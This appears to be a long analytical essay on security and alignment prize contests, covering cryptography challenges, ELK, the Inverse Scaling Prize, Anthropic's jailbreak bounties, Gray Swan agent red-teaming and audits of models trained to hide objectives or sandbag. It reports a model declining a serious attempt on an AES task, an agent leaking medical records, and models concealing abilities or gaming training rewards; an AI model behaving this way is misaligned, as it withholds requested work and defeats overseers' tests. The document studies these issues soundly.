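The fix-it phase was less successful. In the gallery contest, teams submitted 24,796 test cases, of which the oracle rejected 15,314. The organisers left the builders to work out which of the remaining 9,482 exposed the same flaw. Builders could recover points by showing that one repair dealt with several reports, but many did not try. Their repairs covered 23 per cent of the accepted reports in the gallery contest, 38 per cent in the bank contest and 45 per cent in the data-server contest. In that last contest, Parker and colleagues offered some lower-ranked teams money to encourage repairs, with no measurable effect. They concluded that the points a program lost to breakers were not a good measure of its quality.

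### Builders as breakers

Of the 141 teams in the break-it phase, 115 had also qualified as builders. Parker and colleagues estimate that these teams found about four more security bugs than the others, after adjusting for team size and differences between the contests. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to 7.92, so the advantage may be tiny or quite large, and the p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold. On the overall break score, which also counts ordinary bugs, the builders' advantage was not statistically significant.

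The teams compared may also have differed in programming ability, as Parker and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 26 breaking teams that did not qualify as builders, 18 had tried to write a program and failed. The result is therefore some evidence that successful builders are worth asking to find flaws, but much weaker evidence that building a system first makes someone a better breaker. The correlation is enough for a sponsor deciding whom to invite, but a sponsor deciding whether to require every breaker to build something would need to know the cause.

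Most contestants were students in an online cybersecurity course, but they had nine or ten years of programming experience on average, and their average age was between 30 and 35. About a third of them had computer science degrees. Their results probably carry over fairly well to ordinary software development, although the programs were small and the teams had only two weeks to write them.

They carry over less well to cryptanalysis or alignment. Many of the security flaws were familiar mistakes, such as leaving out encryption, using weak random numbers or failing to check who had sent a message. Someone who has just avoided those mistakes knows where to look for them. Breaking a respected cipher more often takes an idea that its designers and their rivals have all missed. Castryck and Decru did find their attack on SIKE after trying to build on the scheme, which fits the idea that builders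 make good breakers, but that is only one example. Rival builders may also share blind spots, as the overlap among ARC's entries suggests.

### The tournament that ARC did not run

In 2021 or early 2022, a commenter on the ELK report liked another commenter's idea of a tournament between builders and breakers. ARC replied that it was planning a narrower contest for ELK proposals, and went ahead with that instead.

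A tournament could have borrowed much of its scoring from the Maryland contests. Entrants would submit training strategies and attack one another's, and those who found the same counterexample would split its points. ARC would no longer have had to imagine every failure itself, but it would still have had to judge each counterexample, because no oracle can run a training strategy in an imagined world and report whether the resulting model is honest. If each of the 197 proposals had come with one counterexample to each of five others, ARC would have had 985 to assess. It would also have had to decide which of them were the same, which it had found difficult even with its own counterexamples.

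Judging might have been easier in one respect, because ARC would have been choosing between two developed arguments instead of arguing one side itself. The breaker would have had a reason to make the best case that his scenario was possible, and the builder would have had a reason to find any contradiction in it. However, entrants competing for a prize might not have argued candidly.

### A prize for settling a conjecture either way

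The Ethereum Foundation's Proximity Prize is a *two-sided contest*, one that pays for an answer in either direction. According to Goyal, Guruswami and colleagues (2026), in *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps*, it offers $1 million for proving or disproving certain conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes. A codeword in such a code is the list of values that a polynomial of degree less than k takes at n fixed points. The distance between two lists of n numbers is the fraction of positions in which they differ.

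A succinct proof system lets someone convince a verifier that a long computation was correct, with very little work by the verifier. The verifier often has to check that several long lists are all close to codewords. Testing each list separately would take too long, so the verifier tests a combination of them instead. With two lists f and g, it picks a random number z and tests f + zg.

The shortcut is safe only if bad lists rarely combine into a good one. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property that guarantees this, called a *proximity gap*. If sufficiently many of the combinations f + zg are close to the code, then f and g must also be close to it, perhaps with some loss. The conjectures concern how large a distance can count as "close" before this stops being true.

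Let R = k/n be the rate of the code. Until recently, the best proofs covered only distances below 1 − √R, while the most anyone could hope for was close to 1 − R. For R = 1/4, these limits are 0.5 and 0.75. Designers would like to use the larger distance because it reduces the verifier's work. If a list is at distance δ from the code, a check at one random position misses the problem with probability roughly 1 − δ. To bring the chance of missing it down to 2^−128, the verifier needs 128 checks when δ is 0.5 but only 64 when δ is 0.75.

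According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), proof systems in use today aim for 128-bit security, but have the full guarantee only if the conjectures hold. The Foundation therefore had a practical reason to pay for disproofs as well as proofs. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the questions in detail, so contestants have a common statement of what they need to prove or refute.

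The Foundation dates the launch to 2026, but it seems to have announced the prize in November 2025. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement*, which appeared that month, reports that within days researchers had published strong results in favour of the conjecture and counterexamples for particular parameters. In April 2026, Kambiré's *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* completed a proof that Krachun and Kazanin had sketched. The proof shows that for one family of Reed–Solomon codes, the property fails at distances slightly below 1 − R. The shortfall is at most proportional to 1/log n, so the failures move closer to 1 − R as the code gets longer.

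Goyal and Guruswami, meanwhile, had proved proximity gaps for distances approaching 1 − R when the n points are chosen at random. In July 2026, Goyal and colleagues improved that result. The two lines of work concern different codes, so they do not contradict each other. The most ambitious version of the conjecture is false for at least one family of codes, and something close to it is true for typical random ones, but much of the range above 1 − √R remains open. In August the Foundation still described the security of deployed systems as dependent on unproved conjectures.

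An unclaimed two-sided prize is weaker evidence for a conjecture than an unclaimed breaker prize. If the conjecture is false, let q be the chance that somebody refutes it while the prize is open. If it is true, let p be the chance that somebody proves it in that time. If nobody claims the prize, the odds that the conjecture is true change by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − q). Suppose the prior and q are both 0.5. If p is zero, as in a breaker prize, the probability that the conjecture is true rises to 0.67. If p is 0.1, it rises to 0.64, and if p is 0.5, it stays at 0.5.

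In return, the sponsor gets contestants who can switch from proving a claim to refuting it. A mathematician who is stuck on a proof may discover where a counterexample would have to lie. In a builder prize that discovery ends his chance of winning, but in a two-sided contest he can look for the counterexample and compete for the same money. The contest also gives him no reason to prefer one answer, which removes the incentive problem that ARC's proposers faced.

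### An AI system's attack on HAWK

These arrangements all developed when a serious search took a lot of an expert's time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much cheaper search. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours. Anthropic estimates the cost at roughly $100,000, based on its prices for the model. HAWK was a third-round candidate in a NIST competition for signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

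HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether such a symmetry could be found. Mythos Preview found one. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

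The attack still becomes exponentially harder as the keys grow, and The Hacker News (2026) noted that HAWK's two larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could have restored the original security level by doubling the key size, but the scheme would have lost many of its advantages over others. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that they withdrew it from the competition instead. Anthropic has an interest in advertising what its model can do, so the withdrawal helps confirm that the attack was serious.

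The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work.

Here, $100,000 bought an attack that specialists had missed for two years, though Schneier thought that sum too little for a thorough analysis. But this is the cost of a successful search. Anthropic published the strongest attacks it had found, and a fair average would also include failed searches. If each search cost $100,000 and one in five succeeded, each success would cost $500,000, ten times what Microsoft paid for the harder SIKE instance. The estimate also excludes the researcher's time and the cost of developing the model.

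Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack of its type on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten, making it between 200 and 800 times faster. The model took about a week, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers either, then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct. Nobody can check the attack by running it, because it would require 2^105 chosen messages. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researchers could run it from start to finish.

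The AES work also exposed a new way for a search to fail. In early runs, the model produced messages saying that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy to find, and it did not make a serious attempt. It also tried to switch to a different cipher. A researcher had to tell it several times that the aim was a new and difficult result. A sponsor who knows only that someone ran a capable model against a target therefore cannot tell whether the model made a serious attempt to attack it.

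Cheaper searches help whoever has to find the flaws. An organiser can run a model against every entry, a proposer can run one before submitting, and an outsider can try more targets for the same money. The benefit is smaller if they all use the same model, since its runs may take similar approaches and miss the same flaws.

### Machine-written reports and the people who read them

AI has also made it easy to write a report about a flaw that does not exist. The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of security flaws through HackerOne. It ended the bounty because junk reports written with AI became so common during 2025 and early 2026. LWN, a news site that covers free software, lists what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried first. He added a form that required people to declare any use of AI, but they stopped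 admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped somewhat but not enough.

Such measures struggle because sending reports can be profitable even when almost all of them are invalid. Suppose a report costs $1 to produce with an AI tool and has one chance in a thousand of winning $5,000. The sender can expect $5 for each dollar he spends, so he has reason to send as many as he can. Paying only for valid reports protects the sponsor's prize money, but if each report takes an hour to review, reviewers still spend a thousand hours for every valid one.

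Curl briefly took reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne in March 2026 but, according to the website CoClaw, did not bring back the rewards. Stenberg wrote that April in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report still showed signs of AI use. About 15 or 16 per cent of the new reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

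Removing the money probably removed some of the junk, but AI tools were also improving during the same months. The change in curl's rewards also can't explain the same trends at other projects. In what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, people from more than twenty other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed them.

The better reports did not reduce the reviewers' work. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was working more than ever. At one report a day and a success rate of 15 or 16 per cent, reviewers would confirm about 57 vulnerabilities a year and read about 300 other reports. They would then have to fix the vulnerabilities, and Stenberg pointed out that attackers could use the same tools to find them before users installed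 the fixes.

How much this harms a contest depends on how it checks entries. A factoring challenge is barely affected, because a computer can reject a million wrong answers in seconds. The Maryland contests would have handled it reasonably well, since the oracle rejected about three-fifths of the test cases in the gallery contest and the rules capped the number of reports against each program. A contest like ARC's is much more vulnerable, because a person has to read every proposal, and a long, plausible proposal that fails for a subtle reason takes longer to judge than an obviously bad one.

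In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation opened Better.codes, a contest for people who use AI agents to search for proofs. Contestants work on a single problem from the Proximity Prize research and try to raise the proven lower bound on its security, with a target of 128 bits. They write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program confirms that they have proved the specified theorem and not an easier one. Wrong proofs therefore take up the organisers' computing time but almost no human attention.

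better.codes keeps accepted proofs in a public repository, along with notes, new techniques and results showing that some approach is impossible. Later contestants can read these and avoid dead ends, which they can't do in a contest that records only successful breaks. But better.codes can work this way only because its organisers wrote out the exact theorem in Lean before anyone entered. ARC could not state ELK that precisely in 2022.

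## Breaker prizes tried on AI systems

Claims about AI models are rarely exact enough to state as a theorem in Lean. Sponsors have still offered breaker prizes to test these claims, and much of the difficulty has been deciding what counts as a break.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models learn by predicting text, and they get better at it as developers make them larger and train them on more text. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, paid for examples of tasks on which this scaling makes models worse. Its organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, explain in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that they suspected that training on text prediction teaches models some bad habits, such as reciting a memorised phrase when the user has asked for a different one.

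Contestants had to submit at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then ran the task on other families of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people check a sample of the answers. Otherwise, a contestant could have made better models score lower by reversing the answer key of an easy true-or-false quiz.

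The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000. They awarded none of the larger prizes, mainly because the submitted tasks did not show well enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google then tried the winning tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. They report in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) that performance kept falling as models grew on only four of the eleven tasks. On six others, it fell and then rose again.

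| Winning task | What the model has to do | Trend across PaLM models |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | give a famous quotation a different ending | U-shaped |
| Redefine | use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | down |
| Prompt Injection | obey an instruction to ignore later instructions | down |
| Modus Tollens | infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | U-shaped |
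| Pattern Match Suppression | break a repeating pattern when told to | down |
| NeQA | answer a question that contains an added "not" | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | round to significant figures, not decimal places | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | choose the new fact that would explain an event | down |
| Hindsight Neglect | judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | up |

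Hindsight Neglect shows how a trend of larger models doing worse might reverse. The prompt contains ten worked examples of bets, each with a verdict on whether the person was right to take it. In all ten, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones happen to lose. In the last question, David takes a bet with a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5, and he wins. He was wrong to take it, because he would lose $46.70 on average. Small models answer more or less at random, while larger ones pick up the pattern that winners made the right decision and so consistently get the question wrong. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model may eventually become capable enough to ignore the misleading pattern and do the real task, though they call this explanation speculative. OpenAI reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with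 GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 per cent with GPT-4.

On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, so the reversals do not mean that larger models had mastered the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 performed poorly on Memo Trap. But when Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, the four remaining downward trends became U-shaped or flat.

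A winning entry in this contest was therefore less durable than a factorisation. The winners had shown that performance fell over the range of sizes tested, and that remains true. But the prediction that performance would keep falling in larger, untested models did not hold for PaLM on seven of the eleven tasks. Improvement with size can also reverse. On Prompt Injection, McKenzie and colleagues saw performance improve at first and then get worse, so a sponsor who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted continued improvement.

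*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later described similar failures on tasks where a model's accuracy falls as it spends more computation on answering, rather than as its size increases.

### The contest about birds and bicycles

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model err, such as a photograph with small changes that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a two-sided contest in which attackers could submit any picture. Most earlier work had limited them to small changes in existing pictures. Five researchers at Google Brain wrote the paper with Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI and later co-wrote ARC's report on ELK.

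Defenders would submit a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or declines to answer. To qualify, it would have to classify 80 per cent of ordinary pictures in a test set correctly, but it could decline to answer on the rest and on anything an attacker sent. Attackers would get the program's source code and the trained model. They would win by finding one picture that at least three human judges unanimously recognised as, say, a bird but the program labelled a bicycle. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that the human judges make unrestricted attacks possible, because the organisers no longer need to know the right label in advance.

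Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days. The organisers would divide the other half into small prizes, of amounts not yet decided, for attackers who broke a defence. They would choose the most promising defences for the paid contest, but a team could also put up the attackers' prize for its own defence. Whoever broke the defence would keep that money. If nobody did, the team would get it back along with its share of the defenders' prize. This rule gives builders a financial reason to attack their own work thoroughly first, a reason ARC's proposers lacked.

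Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues wanted defenders to beat three fixed attacks in an unpaid warm-up. They warned that success in the warm-up might mean little. To illustrate this, they wrote a defence of a few lines that added random noise to each picture and hid the model's confidence score. It completely stopped two of the three attacks but did not make the model any better at recognising birds.

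In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100 per cent against all three attacks, compared with 92, 2 and 4 per cent for an undefended model. By April 2020 the organisers were verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest, according to the project's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The entry lists the last change to the project's files as September 2020, and the project's own page of the same name still describes the contest as yet to begin. The paid phase seems never to have opened, so the contest's most interesting rules remain untried.

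Other organisers ran an attack-only contest in 2021. Its stated aim was to find more effective attack algorithms and so speed up research on robustness (*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, 2021).

### Anthropic's paid tests of its classifiers

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that read users' inputs and the main model's outputs, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. Anthropic was mainly concerned with *universal* jailbreaks, strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a subject.

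*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty for people Anthropic selected from 800 applicants. The company then opened a different test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025).

| | Invitation-only bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons |
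| Complete win | one strategy that answers ten forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | one strategy that gets detailed answers to eight forbidden questions |
| Money offered | up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered | $10,000 for first answering all eight, $20,000 for first doing so with a universal jailbreak |
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 got past the first question |
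| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 hours by the 339 |
| Result | no universal jailbreak in 113 reports | four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The bounty's prototype was easier to defend than a commercial product would be. It refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and a filter that strict can be expected to block many attacks too. Anthropic later reduced the increase in refusals to 0.38 percentage points, but with a new version of the classifiers that the bounty's contestants had not specifically attacked.

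One report in the bounty at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues attributed it to the way Anthropic had installed the classifiers, which let contestants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is reasonable if the question is whether the classifiers recognise harmful text. But a person trying to build a weapon would not care which part of the system had failed, and Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend testing the whole installation.

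The judging was also imperfect. A language model marked each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model would typically supply. The best-paid reports got most of their marks because contestants exploited weaknesses in this scoring, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than an unguarded model's. Some of the $95,000 therefore went to people who had exploited the scoring more than they had defeated the safeguard, since contestants had no reason to prefer the harder task of defeating the safeguard.

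In the public demo, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four contestants did on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it could have reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak, just as it had after the bounty. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so the system was as vulnerable on the first day as on the last. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, so the prize may have attracted the people who succeeded, or they may have just needed a week.

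The demo doesn't show that the public is better than invited testers at breaking the classifiers, because it used different classifiers and fewer questions. Contestants could also check answers with an automatic grader, whereas the bounty mostly allowed one retry after feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test dangerous instructions by following them. In real use, Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the system. But a real attacker may have more than a week. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers can help reduce the risk, especially in combination with other methods.

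Anthropic had planned to pay $30,000 for the demo, but added $25,000 for the two other contestants who had passed all eight questions. Anthropic considered one of these contestants' jailbreaks borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last, the contestant had to feed the model parts of the answer.

The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, which is why it paid out so much without a complete win. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as that model gave, no report contained answers to more than five,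 and the best contestant got six across all his reports.

Sharma and colleagues defend the universal standard by arguing that someone without expertise needs reliable, detailed help at nearly every step of a long process. Their simple model treats the best contestant's score of six out of ten as a 0.6 chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting one at all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. The contest results cast doubt on the assumption that every step is equally difficult, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. An attacker might need help with only a few steps, which might be easy ones. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for an attacker who already knows most of the process, whereas Anthropic's standard fits the complete novice it had in mind.

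One of Schneier's complaints about cracking contests doesn't apply to these tests, because Anthropic could see the failed attempts. Every attack passed through its servers, so it could estimate how much time people spent, though partly from their own reports. The roughly $92,000 it paid for jailbreak reports comes to less than $20 per estimated hour, far below the $125 an hour that Schneier assumed for a competent cryptanalyst in 1998.

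Usage logs can still overstate the effort spent on attacks, because people may join a bounty to use the model for free. Sharma and colleagues counted a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and three classifier blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes tests of a later version, counts queries only from users whose queries were refused by the classifiers more than 5 per cent of the time. Its bounty used eight target questions and kept the half-detail threshold.

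Anthropic has continued to pay for attacks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That programme, also by invitation, ended in May 2025, and Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums and that concerned biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets accepted participants report universal jailbreaks at any time. Like other bug bounties, it does not test one fixed target.

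### Gray Swan's public contests

The security company Gray Swan AI has run contests based on the opposite assumption, that every language model can be jailbroken. In its *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024), it told contestants that some models can be jailbroken in seconds and others much more slowly. The contest offered $40,000 in bounties, and the goal was to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Potential targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and five other providers.

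If everyone expects every model to be broken, a claimed prize reveals little about whether a model is secure. The useful result is how long each model lasts. A race can compare models this way if contestants attack them all equally hard. But contestants may start with the models they expect to be easiest, so a model could last longer because fewer people had tried to break it.

Gray Swan's later AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge tested *agents*, AI systems that use software tools as well as produce text. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as a large public competition with cash rewards, run under realistic conditions. In one successful attack, a contestant got an assistant to retrieve and disclose another patient's medical records, against its privacy policy.

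A break of this kind is easier to judge than a jailbreak that produces text. Anthropic's grader had to decide whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, but an agent either retrieved the records or did not, and the software can log the request. The judge still needs a clear policy that forbids the action.

Gray Swan also adds successful attacks to benchmarks and public leaderboards. Other developers can then test their models against these attacks, much as entrants in the ELK contest had to answer ARC's existing counterexamples. But once developers know the attacks, the benchmark becomes a fixed test, like the warm-up for the bird-and-bicycle contest, and a safeguard can pass by handling only those attacks.

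### What builders miss when they test their own work

Developers usually test a safeguard themselves before they publish it. They know that fixed tests are too easy, and many now try *adaptive attacks*, designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The defences used various strategies, and their developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen.

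*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar problem with language models. Stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and against *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read. As the title suggests, one cause is that builders choose their tests before publishing a defence, and attackers can then study it before choosing an attack. Like ARC's proposers, builders also have little incentive to keep looking for flaws.

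Anthropic's work allows a closer comparison between a developer's own tests and a paid attack. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of which 86 per cent succeeded without classifiers and 4.4 per cent with the improved classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single method in their automated test could get the model to answer all ten target questions, and they took this to suggest that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks. Like the automated test, the public demo concerned chemical weapons, and within a week a contestant found a universal jailbreak that the automated test had given no sign of. The comparison is inexact because the demo used a different number of questions and a different grader.

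Part of the explanation is that 4.4 per cent is an average over attempts that Anthropic chose, while an attacker needs only the attempts that work. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts at one question, and an 89 per cent chance in fifty. Real attempts are not independent, since similar ones tend to fail together, but a person can learn from each failure and concentrate on whatever nearly worked. The 339 contestants in the demo had more than 300,000 conversations with the system, so even a very rare success was likely to occur.

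An average is useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard, and it can show that casual attackers will usually fail, but it poorly predicts what the most successful of several hundred motivated people will achieve. To find that out, a developer has to let them try. Anthropic's two tests suggest that the result may depend on how long they have and how quickly they learn whether an attack has worked.

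### Visible failures and hidden motives

In all these contests, the judges could assess only what a system did when people tested or attacked it, such as whether it mislabelled a picture, gave a forbidden answer or disclosed a private record. Such a result can prove that a safeguard failed or that a trend held over a range of models, but it does not show why the model behaved as it did. The winners of Anthropic's demo had to get past classifiers that are separate from Claude, so their success may reveal more about the classifiers than about Claude. McKenzie and colleagues inferred the causes of inverse scaling from patterns in the models' answers and presented those causes as hypotheses.

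Good behaviour in a contest is just as ambiguous. If every conversation is recognisably a test, a model that always refuses dangerous requests would earn the same score as one that refuses only when it can tell that someone is testing it. A breaker prize would expose the second model only if a contestant made a test look like ordinary use. McKenzie and colleagues raised a version of this problem in 2023, suggesting that larger models might become better at recognising when people are monitoring them and might then behave differently when nobody is.

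## Which alignment assumptions each kind of prize can test

If a developer suspects that a model behaves well only when observed, offering a prize for bad behaviour can't settle the question. Whether a prize can test a claim depends on a few conditions, and different claims about AI systems fail different ones.

### What each structure needs

A breaker prize needs:

- a fixed target, so that every attempt bears on the same claim;
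- a failure that both sides recognise, so that the sponsor can't argue a winner out of the money;
- attempts that outsiders can afford;
- a link from the challenge instance to the real system.

In cryptography, the link between a challenge and the assumption it tests can be strong. Naor wants it to run both ways, so that anyone who can solve the challenge can also break the assumption. His best examples include the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover x from g^x modulo a prime. To find a particular x, a solver can pick a random r, multiply g^x by g^r to get g^(x+r), solve that random instance and subtract r. A method that works on random instances therefore works on all of them. Nobody has a comparable result linking a small language model to a large one.

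A builder prize needs a large unexplored space of possible solutions, or the sponsor will pay for repeats of what it has already tried. ARC told contestants that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies. The prize also needs a critic who can find the flaw in a bad proposal, or the sponsor will reward proposals for being persuasive even when they are flawed.

### Four claims compared

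| Claim | Breaker prize | Builder prize |
|---|---|---|
| This number is hard to factor | all four conditions hold | there are no promising proofs of hardness to choose among |
| This deployed safeguard withholds certain answers | the target does not stay fixed | both conditions hold, with paid attackers as critics |
| This training strategy yields an honest reporter in the worst case | the two sides may not agree on what counts as a failure | both conditions hold in part, but the critic can miss a flaw |
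| This trained model has no deceptive motive | the two sides may not agree on what counts as a failure | the critic has no known answer to mark against |

A breaker prize for factoring a particular number tests the claim that nobody will find its factors with realistic effort. No single number is hard to factor in the strict sense, because a program that prints its two factors runs instantly. A builder would have to submit a proof of hardness, which complexity theory can't yet supply.

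A safeguard on a commercial model comes close to meeting the conditions for a breaker prize. Outsiders can afford to attack it because they only need to type prompts, and judges can recognise most failures using a list of forbidden answers. But companies keep adjusting their safeguards, so each result applies only to the version that contestants attacked. A sponsor can freeze one version for a contest, but then has to argue that the result also holds for the next version.

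A precisely written training strategy is a fixed target, and looking for a counterexample takes only time. But the two sides may disagree about the counterexample in a way that no judge can settle by running a program. For example, some ELK entrants proposed to recognise a dishonest reporter by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC replied that training might produce an *obfuscated* reporter, one so scrambled that nobody could adapt it to any other task, and noted that researchers widely consider even extreme forms of obfuscation possible. An entrant could accept that such a program exists and still doubt that training would ever find it. ARC argued, however, that if imitating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, even a scrambled imitator may be simpler than an honest translator.

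Contestants can test a claim about motive by attacking the actual model, but it is hard to recognise when the claim has failed. Suppose a contestant catches the model contradicting something it said in another conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that calling this strategic deception requires a judgement about how the model would have behaved in other situations. The model may be playing a character, or the prompt may have changed what it believes, in which case both statements could be honest.

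A program's output does not settle what the program knows or is trying to do, and cryptographers have met a version of this difficulty. Given g and h modulo a prime, anyone can produce the pair g^z and h^z by choosing z first. The *knowledge of exponent* assumption says that no other way is feasible, so any program that outputs such a pair must "know" z. Naor could not fit this assumption into any of his three classes of falsifiable assumption. A contestant can submit a program that outputs correct pairs, but the judge can't easily show that no other program could extract z from it.

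A builder prize could still pay for methods of detecting deceptive motives, but critics could test those methods only on models whose motives they already knew.

### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers have tried to create such models by training them to have a hidden aim or habit. They then asked people who didn't know what it was to find it. They call these models *model organisms*, by analogy with laboratory animals.

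Samuel Marks and colleagues reported an early audit of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit the scoring system used in its training and to conceal that objective. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent later attempted the same task and succeeded 13 per cent of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, but running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

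Auditors did much worse when their opponents were trying to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the team could give them odd habits as decoys. Under the rules, a model counted as sandbagging only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher with the password.

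After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, when random guessing would average 2.5. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate, but a sponsor who paid for plausible evidence of deception, without knowing which models were sandbagging, might have paid for three false accusations.

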